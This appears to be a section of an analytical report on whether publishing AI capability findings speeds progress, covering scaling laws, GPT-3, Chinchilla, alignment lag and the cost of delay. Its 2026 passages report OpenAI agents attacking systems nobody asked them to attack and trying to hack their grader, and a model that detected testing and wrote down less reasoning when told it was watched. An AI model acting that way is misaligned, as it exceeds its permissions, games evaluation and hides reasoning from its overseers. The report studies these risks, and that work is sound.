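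The Transformer paper sets something close to an upper limit on how much a single publication can speed up AI progress. If the most influential machine learning paper of its decade brought later systems forward by about a year, very few papers can have done more. It is a poor guide to the typical publication, because people discuss it only now that they know how it turned out. A publisher deciding in 2017 would have had to average over all the papers that looked equally promising. Suppose one such paper in fifty speeds progress up by a year and the others by a week each. The expected speed-up from any one of them is then about two weeks, and half of that comes from the chance that it is the one-year paper, which nobody can identify in advance.

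## Test case: the scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022

The Transformer gave developers a better design. The scaling-law papers that followed contained little new technique, but they showed that spending more on that design would reliably produce a better model. Most of their effect on the pace of AI therefore belongs under s, the term for investment and attention, which is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

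### How the error falls with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a Transformer's loss L falls as a smooth power of three quantities:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076, L = (D₀/D)^0.095, L = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, C is the training compute, and N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Each formula holds when the other quantities are not the bottleneck.

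Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.050) is 2^20.

These returns diminish steeply, but people found them encouraging because they were so regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude without bending at the top, and details such as the network's depth and width hardly mattered. A company that wanted a better model could calculate how much compute to buy instead of waiting for another invention like the Transformer.

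Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. They recommended increasing N as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would become 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks inconsistent with the loss exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with size. Kaplan and colleagues preferred size because their larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," but their advice turned out to be wrong.

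### Baidu's version in 2017

Much of this was already public. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. They also suggested using such curves to estimate the data and compute needed to beat the best existing systems.

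Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu paper perhaps the closest work to theirs, yet the companies best placed to act on it did not. The fullest study of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, which follows nine models from several companies. Cottier concluded that before GPT-3 came out, Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like it, but lacked the insight that such models were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable, even though the Baidu paper had been public for more than two years.

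It's hard to say why readers passed over the Baidu paper. It related error mainly to data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues offered a rule for turning a compute budget into a model. Baidu also had no giant model to back up its curves. Whatever the reason, a finding can be public for years without much effect, and a later paper can still speed up progress by convincing people of it. A researcher who says her finding is "already out there" has to ask whether anybody is acting on it.

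### GPT-3 as the demonstration

In May 2020, four months after its scaling-law paper, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It reports on eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but was otherwise much the same kind of system.

The scaling laws could predict the loss of such a model, but not which abilities a lower loss would bring. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability. GPT-3 showed one such change, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities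 came merely from a larger model and more data.

OpenAI kept the model behind an interface because it thought the model would be the hardest part for bad actors to recreate. Toby Shevlane, whom Cottier quotes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, reported that some researchers saw the paper as the risky part of the release. They argued that it showed the benefits of scale to many onlookers and so gave the world less time to prepare.

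The two papers probably had more influence together than either would have had alone. The scaling laws might have been largely overlooked, as Baidu's curves were, if GPT-3 had not followed. GPT-3 would still have been an impressive result on its own, but rivals would have had to guess whether the next tenfold increase in scale would also be worthwhile.

### How quickly rivals followed

Some informed observers expected no other lab to follow OpenAI. The writer Gwern Branwen, an early enthusiast for scaling, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to compete, but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. In late October 2020, he noted that no model had come near GPT-3's size in the 152 days since its announcement.

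DeepMind began training one the next month. This was Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, which it trained in November and December 2020 and published a year later. Branwen could not have known this, but his mistake shows the risk of estimating what rivals are doing from what they have published. In 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to the passage where he had asked whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

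Other developers took longer. Cottier dates the first successful replication of GPT-3 to May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI had tried and fallen short. The main obstacle was the price of compute, followed by the shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. He roughly estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that all its compute, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved.

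Published detail helped these followers only modestly. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's settings saves anyone who copies it about 8 percent of the compute. Copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month, while the lack of open training code delayed it by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He doubts that any of this made much difference to Google or DeepMind, which mainly needed to know that the approach worked.

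So OpenAI could have removed every technical detail from the GPT-3 paper and still given its strongest rivals what they lacked, the knowledge that such a model was possible. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Wiener argued that the one secret worth keeping was that the bomb could be built, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it.

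### How much of the speed-up came from publishing

The first of Cottier's two relevant estimates is that GPT-3 came out 11 months earlier than people would have expected, with a 90 percent interval from 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three much weaker estimates. One extrapolates the average trend in training compute and puts GPT-3 in June 2022, two years after its actual release. Another allows for leading models often being well above the trend and gives a delay of only two months. The third rests on an offhand remark by one researcher. All three concern when GPT-3 would have appeared without OpenAI's unusual willingness to spend, so they are little help in estimating the paper's effect.

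His second estimate is closer to the question. He guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether the speedup came from the paper, the excitement after it or inside knowledge before it. The excitement grew most when people began posting what they had done with OpenAI's interface, not when the paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for use in alignment research. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push."

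Speeding up OpenAI's rivals by six months is not the same as speeding up the frontier by six months, because OpenAI already believed its own scaling laws and would have kept building larger models even if it hadn't published them. The effect on the frontier depends on how much extra money the papers brought into the whole field, and for how long.

Suppose the papers persuaded developers to increase training compute 5-fold a year instead of 4-fold, while algorithms improved 3-fold a year in either case. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and progress would be about 9 percent faster (ln 15 / ln 12 = 1.09). After five years at this pace, developers would reach a given level of capability more than five months earlier than they otherwise would have.

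But somebody else would probably have made the same case before long. Cottier guesses that without the papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3. If so, publishing sped up spending for only six months, which advanced progress by about two weeks. Even if the papers had doubled the growth rate, from 2.5-fold to 5-fold, those six months would have advanced progress by less than seven weeks.

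The growth rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the later spending these papers prompted, but a speedup of a few weeks is still a reasonable central guess. That is far less than the year by which the Transformer may have sped up progress, but much more than the four days in the dilemma, and close to Christiano's guess of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT.

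The estimate depends heavily on how long everyone else would have remained unconvinced. Baidu's paper is evidence that this could have been a long time, since the field had already ignored the basic regularity for two years. But several companies were training larger and larger models in 2020, and one of them would eventually have noticed how well this was working.

### The Chinchilla correction

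For two years, developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and made their models larger without training them on much more text. Then *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this wasted compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error in the 2020 estimates partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so their estimates for short runs came from models that had stopped before the rate came down, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. At small compute budgets, the best choice therefore seemed to be a very small model with a long run, and the ideal size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than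 100 million parameters, too few to show a slight curve in the trend.

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. In one of its three methods, it fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of text as C^0.51, where C is compute. The other two methods gave similar results. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text.

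To test this, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. The table compares Chinchilla with the largest models Hoffmann and colleagues listed from the preceding period.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
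| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was smaller. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and had only these two large runs to compare.

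Cottier estimates that the correction let developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Effective compute was growing about 11.6-fold a year at the time, so a 3-fold gain equals more than five months of progress. That is about half the lower estimate of the Transformer's value, and it came from advice on how to divide a compute budget. By publishing the original law, OpenAI encouraged rivals to scale but also led them to use their compute inefficiently for two years.

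Those five months shrink if another leading developer already had the correction. DeepMind had it privately while it trained Chinchilla and wrote the paper. It is uncertain whether anyone else did. Every rival model in the table follows the old recipe, which suggests that their developers did not know about the correction when they trained them. But models come out long after developers design them, as Gopher did, so the table can't show what OpenAI or Google knew in early 2022.

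There were already clues in 2020 that the scaling law published that year might be wrong. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that the amount of data should grow faster than the model, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own result disagreed. They also noticed that their equations conflicted at very large scales, because the recommended models would eventually run short of data. Checking took relatively little compute, since the largest runs in DeepMind's nine-budget experiment each used about half a percent of Gopher's. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run had good reason to make the same check, though this doesn't show that any did.

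Suppose there was an even chance that no other leader had the correction, and that rediscovery would have taken six months on average, as Cottier guessed for the original law. For somebody in 2022 worried about AI in 2023, publication would have brought the relevant capability forward by about 11 days. For somebody worried about 2027, the direct effect would have been close to zero, because others would almost certainly have found the correction by then.

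Developers further behind gained more, since they could now match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. Cottier used the correction as his example of an insight that leading developers might have kept private. He guessed that private discussions among them had a 20 percent chance, with an interval from 1 to 50 percent, of leading to one fewer publication of that importance each year.

### What the laws gave to forecasting

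Scaling laws also let people predict a model's final loss before training finishes. OpenAI fitted a curve to the final losses of small models and used it to forecast GPT-4's shortly after its training run began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the forecast was highly accurate, though none of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Safety planning depends on forecasts like this, because a developer that knows roughly how strong its next model will be can prepare tests and security before training ends. Published laws let outsiders make some of these forecasts too, by estimating from a company's computing capacity how much its next model might improve. If OpenAI had kept the law secret, it could have made these forecasts while governments and academic researchers could not. The researcher in the dilemma uses the same kind of curve to measure her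 method's gain.

The curves predict loss well, but a safety planner mostly wants to know about abilities. In 2020, Branwen wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did. OpenAI claimed only that it could reliably predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. The scaling laws are therefore more useful for deciding to build a model, and how much compute to buy for it, than for knowing what the model will be able to do.

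## Whether faster is worse: alignment that lags behind capabilities

Publishing a finding that makes powerful AI arrive sooner does harm only if the lost time would have been useful. The most common reason to think it would have been is that alignment lags behind capabilities, so each capability finding leaves alignment less time to catch up.

### The argument and its formula

The argument has four steps.

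1. On some date, D, AI systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe if they pursue goals nobody intended.
2. On another date, A, alignment becomes good enough to prevent this.
3. Publishing a capability finding brings D forward by more than it brings A forward.
4. Publishing therefore makes it more likely that D comes before A.

Nobody knows either date, so publishing changes a probability. Let the gap be D minus A, in years, so that danger comes first whenever the gap is below zero. If a finding brings danger forward by d and alignment forward by a, the gap shrinks by d − a. This changes the outcome only where alignment would have arrived first by less than d − a. The probability of that is roughly

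added risk ≈ f(0) × (d − a),

where f(0) is the density of the gap at zero, meaning the probability, per year of gap, that the two dates nearly coincide.

This example uses an invented density of 3 percentage points of risk per year. A finding that brings danger forward by three months and alignment by two has a net shift of one month, so it adds 3 × 1/12, or 0.25, points of risk. The compute-saving method speeds up progress by four days. If none of that speed-up helps alignment, publishing the method adds about 0.03 points, or 1 chance in 3,000.

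The density depends on how close together someone expects the two dates to be. The table uses a bell curve for their uncertainty about the gap, so they think there is about a two-in-three chance that the true gap is within one standard deviation of their best guess.

| Chance that danger comes first | Risk added by a one-month shift, standard deviation of 5 years | Risk added by a one-month shift, standard deviation of 1 year |
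|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |
| 8% | 0.25 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 0.66 points | 3.3 points |
| 92% | 0.25 points | 1.2 points |
| 98% | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |

With a standard deviation of five years, the density is 3 points both for someone who thinks alignment will probably be ready seven years early and for someone who thinks it will probably be seven years late. In either case, a month would seldom change the outcome. One more paper looks most harmful to people who think the race between alignment and capabilities is close, and to people who expect both dates within a few years.

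The formula leaves out the possibility that developers wait, and the argument assumes that they won't wait long enough. If they refused to build dangerous systems until alignment was ready, D could not come before A, and publishing would do no harm of this kind.

### What developers saw and did in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons when he called for slower progress in September. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping to build the next generation. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry,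 including at Anthropic.

The incident is good evidence that alignment was inadequate in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about when such behaviour becomes catastrophic, and the figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own guess.

Developers also have trouble telling how well aligned a model is. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, but it released Astra even though the testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe. Interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside AI models, might help, but Amodei wrote in 2025 that it lagged behind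 the AI field as a whole.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better operations inside AI labs, alignment, interpretability, and more model testing. In terms of the formula, he believes the density is high. To illustrate with figures that aren't his, if two years lowered the risk from 20 percent to 10, the density would average 5 points per year.

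By the end of November, Anthropic had started to slow down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, which Amodei described as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

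These steps gain little time. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect with a model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The training delay, which he puts at six weeks, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Lifland warns that these are all medians of wide distributions.

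By these estimates, the researcher's four-day paper would more than undo Anthropic's six-week training delay. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models, but a company that delays training to buy time also has a reason to look at what it publishes.

Amodei has a commercial interest here. His company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he presents coordinated pacing as a way to slow down without giving up commercial advantage, which suits a company near the front. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But delaying its own training is a sacrifice for Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what he believes than an essay would be.

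### Alignment research needs something to study

Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt step 3. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that slowing down to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their mostly theoretical work did little good and may have misled people. She expected a pause to bring another "winter," in which false ideas become entrenched because nobody can test them. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, also says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

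Suppose this is entirely right, and alignment always takes two years from the day researchers first have a suitable model to study. If a finding that gives a one-off saving of compute is published before that day, it brings the first suitable model and the first dangerous one forward equally, so alignment loses no time. If it is published after that day, it brings only the dangerous model forward, which leaves less time for alignment. Amodei can then consistently call a pause in 2023 pointless and a slowdown in 2026 urgent, and a finding that was harmless in 2023 might do harm now.

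Some preparation doesn't depend on having suitable models. Governments need time to pass laws, universities to train researchers, and the public to decide what it wants. A finding published in 2023 may have left less time for this, though people do more of this work once they can see what AI can do.

Rodriguez points out that researchers could keep studying existing models even if developers stopped building more powerful ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well. If he is right, researchers could go on learning from them for some time without a stronger model.

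Belrose's critics also questioned whether the work done on real models counts as progress. She had cited reinforcement learning from human feedback as a success, but one commenter replied that it may only teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. If so, alignment is further off than the polite behavior of current chatbots suggests.

### AI systems that do alignment research

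Capable AI might also speed up alignment by doing the research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, hopes for this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. If AI systems do most of the research, the timing of alignment depends largely on when capable AI arrives. A finding that brings capable AI forward by 30 days might then bring alignment forward by 25, so alignment would lag five days further behind.

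Carlsmith argues that it still matters how long AI systems have to do alignment work, however much of it they do. Suppose automated researchers would need six months to make the next generation safe, and a company using the same systems could build it in four. The company would then need to wait two months. A one-off saving of compute before this stage begins would leave both periods roughly unchanged. A finding that speeds up capability research itself might cut the four months to three, and publishing it is much harder to justify unless it also speeds up alignment research.

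The plan might also fail if alignment can't be divided into pieces that many researchers can work on at once. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that the problem needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, where each step depends on the one before. More AI researchers would not shorten such a sequence, although faster ones would. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous" and does not expect them to deliver high confidence within a year or two.

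Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so the company could use a new model for alignment work during that time. This makes the rule more useful than you would expect from a two-week delay, because it slows dangerous capabilities without slowing the researchers who might make them safe. Withholding a paper doesn't have this selective effect if its method helps train every kind of model.

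### Overhang, and days that are worth more later

Holding progress back may also make later progress faster. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano applied this idea to agents built from language models, on which companies were then spending very little. He argued that early work on them would use up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make in a rush once spending rose. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days.

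He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study real failures and governments pay attention. If b is the number of days that come back later for each day gained now, and w is the worth of a later day compared with a present one, the net loss per day is

1 − b × w.

With Christiano's figures this is 1 − 0.5 × 2, or zero. Speeding up agents would do no net harm, and with a slightly larger b it would help.

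The result is much less favourable to the researcher's method. Christiano said that overhang matters more for agents than for work like hers, which makes language models more efficient. If only a fifth of a day came back, 60 percent of the loss would remain. For better or more numerous chips, he thought a day gained now eventually brings more than a day. The four-day estimate already includes a discount for rediscovery, so if she applied that and the overhang discount in full, she would count part of the same effect twice.

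Belrose argued that a temporary pause makes a sudden jump more likely when the pause ends. In the same debate, David Manheim agreed that this would happen if governments stopped AI for a while and then removed all limits, but said nobody was proposing that. He wanted the halt to lead into international regulation.

Keeping one method secret creates a small overhang, about 30 days of progress in the researcher's case. A field that kept ten such 1.25-fold gains secret and released them together would raise effective compute about ninefold, or somewhat less if the methods overlap. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that is about ten months of progress. People who want whole fields to withhold findings for years therefore need to explain how the findings would eventually be released.

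Christiano was mainly concerned with a different kind of publication, results showing what existing AI systems can and cannot do. He argued that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond mostly to evidence of danger. People who build language models already know much of what these results show, so outsiders learn the most from them. Sharing the results would still attract some investment and speed AI up. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as this harm. He had helped to start the evaluation project whose results he wanted to share, and he acknowledged that his arguments might look suspicious because they all supported the same conclusion.

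He also expected the dangers to become clearer over time, and outsiders have learned a good deal from incidents like the one in July, so one more evaluation may be less useful now. Even so, his argument is a strong reason to treat evaluations differently from training methods. The researcher's paper doesn't show what AI can do, so it has no such benefit to offset the speed-up it causes.

### How the pessimists reply

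Alignment pessimists think Amodei's extra year or two is far too little. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and probably an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed, he would want developers to resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

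Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further. As Carlsmith describes their position, people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. If so, AI progress doesn't help alignment much by producing better models to study. Soares has asked researchers to stop pushing the frontier of capabilities within the current paradigm, calling such work highly anti-social. He suggested that they instead study why modern AI systems work so well, but other researchers replied that this understanding can also make systems more capable.

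Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that developers can make the risks very small. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz says Amodei gives no reason to expect that he would notice in time.

Oddly, pessimists about alignment have less reason than moderates to withhold a single paper that speeds up AI. Somebody who expects alignment to be ready twenty years after dangerous AI, with a standard deviation of five years, would put the added risk of catastrophe at about 0.003 percentage points per year of speedup. In her view, publishing the compute-saving method adds a risk of less than one in a million, because she expects the catastrophe anyway.

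She can answer by changing what A stands for. If she thinks only an international halt would prevent catastrophe, A is the date when governments agree to one. That date may be close to D, so a few days could decide whether the halt comes in time, and four days of speed-up would count about as much for her as for people who think alignment is nearly ready. But she then has to argue that a halt is achievable. Asking every capability researcher to stop also makes more sense as a way to give governments time to agree on a treaty than as a judgement on each paper, because many papers together can move D by months.

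Carlsmith disagrees with people who would give up technical alignment work, because he thinks it makes a real difference in some realistic cases, both with and without a slowdown. He would have developers show at each new level of capability that the next step is safe, and he warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. Under his approach, each level would have its own gap between danger and adequate alignment, and a finding could do harm at several levels.

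### How strong the lag must be

If the lag argument holds, delay reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI, but it also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith estimates that a person's average chance of dying is about 0.75 percent a year, and that humanity's chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1 percent a year. He concludes that even if safe and very powerful AI would remove both risks, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay can easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

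His calculation assumes a worldwide slowdown that works perfectly and has no side effects. Withholding one paper comes closer to that ideal than most policies in that it needs no treaty or police, but it falls further short in that a competitor may already have the method.

Faster progress is harmful on balance when

f(0) × (1 − a/d) > t,

where a/d is how many days alignment gains for each day that danger moves forward, and t is the yearly reduction in risk that makes delay worthwhile. Using Carlsmith's 0.75 percent for t, a density of 3 points per year meets this condition if alignment gains less than three quarters of a day for each day. A density of 1 point, about what follows from Belrose's estimate of 1 to 2 percent for the risk from failed alignment if the standard deviation is five years, meets it only if alignment gains less than a quarter of a day.

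The condition doesn't depend on the size of the finding, so a small saving of compute meets or fails it just as a large one does. Size matters when the researcher compares the net benefit of withholding with the loss to science. Suppose the density is 3 points and alignment gains a third of a day for each day capabilities gain. Withholding the four-day method then has a net benefit of 1.25 points per year for four days, equal to a 1 in 7,300 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If everybody's life is at stake, that is worth more than almost any paper on training methods. But if alignment gains four fifths of a day instead, withholding the paper does harm even before she counts the loss to science. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

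## Whether faster is better: the benefits of early AI and the cost of delay

So far, this report has treated delay mostly as more time for alignment. But during a delay, people also die of diseases that powerful AI might have cured, and poor people stay poor for longer. Someone who gives these losses enough weight will conclude that v, the value of each month that AI arrives sooner, is positive, and will count a speed-up as a reason to publish.

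### What a few days cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against waiting long to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people. His case centres on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He hopes that superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing, and assumes that it could bring everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would prevent about nine in ten of today's deaths. The researcher's compute-saving paper speeds AI up by an expected four days, so on this assumption publishing it would save about 600,000 lives.

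That is a very large benefit for a paper on training methods, but the possible harm is just as large. If each year of speed-up adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, as in an earlier example, the same four days would cause an expected 1.8 million deaths. At half a point per year, they would cause about 450,000, and publishing would do more good than harm.

If AI arrives four days earlier and clinical trials of new medicines start four days earlier, the medicines also arrive four days earlier. A common objection is that trials take years, so the earlier AI would save nobody that week, but the same number of lives would be saved later. The benefit shrinks if something that faster AI does not relieve, such as a shortage of hospitals or trial volunteers, sets the date the medicines arrive. It also shrinks in proportion to any doubt that superintelligence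 could reverse ageing.

The lost growth is easier to estimate. Suppose powerful AI would raise world income growth from 3 to 10 percent a year. While the faster growth lasts, a four-day delay would leave income about 0.07 percent lower. With world output of about $100 trillion, that is roughly $70 billion a year. Someone living on three dollars a day would lose about a fifth of a cent a day, although poor people gain more from each extra dollar than rich people do.

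### Accelerationists and the argument from inevitability

The effective accelerationists make a stronger claim against delay. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the movement's best-known advocate, who writes as Beff Jezos, praised Bostrom's paper and said that the greatest existential risk is deceleration. If he means that slowing down is more likely to destroy humanity than AI is, his claim depends on there being a large danger that only AI can remove. Carlsmith estimated the existential risk unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent a year. On that estimate, a year of delay would make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. To disagree, Jezos would have to think that a year of safety work lowers the risk by less, or that the other dangers are much greater.

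The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue instead that nobody can change where technology is going. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that AI agents will inevitably replace human workers because agents will be far more useful than tools that assist workers. In their view, people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

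The argument is weaker for a publisher than it looks, because if others will soon find the same method anyway, publishing it achieves as little as withholding it. If publishing does bring the date forward, she still has to know whether earlier is better. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, broadly agrees that technology shapes society, but complains that the essay spends only a paragraph and a half on whether the automated world will be good, and offers no evidence. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the claim of inevitability, because he thinks humanity could become better at acting together and then choose its technologies deliberately. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also rejects inevitability, and thinks people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

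### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger of AI widely known, so his 2026 paper surprised some readers. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

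(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, which is a choice that few people want to make. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. In his simplest version, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

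r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

Here P is the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The left side is the risk that a year of waiting removes. The right side is the share of people who would die during that year and miss a successful launch, minus a small term for the year of ordinary life people get while waiting.

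The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are justified when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, it is soon done. Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. They should launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good, and some aversion to gambling with years of life, a 20 percent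 risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of 1.1 years. Humanity would then launch with an 18 percent chance of killing everyone.

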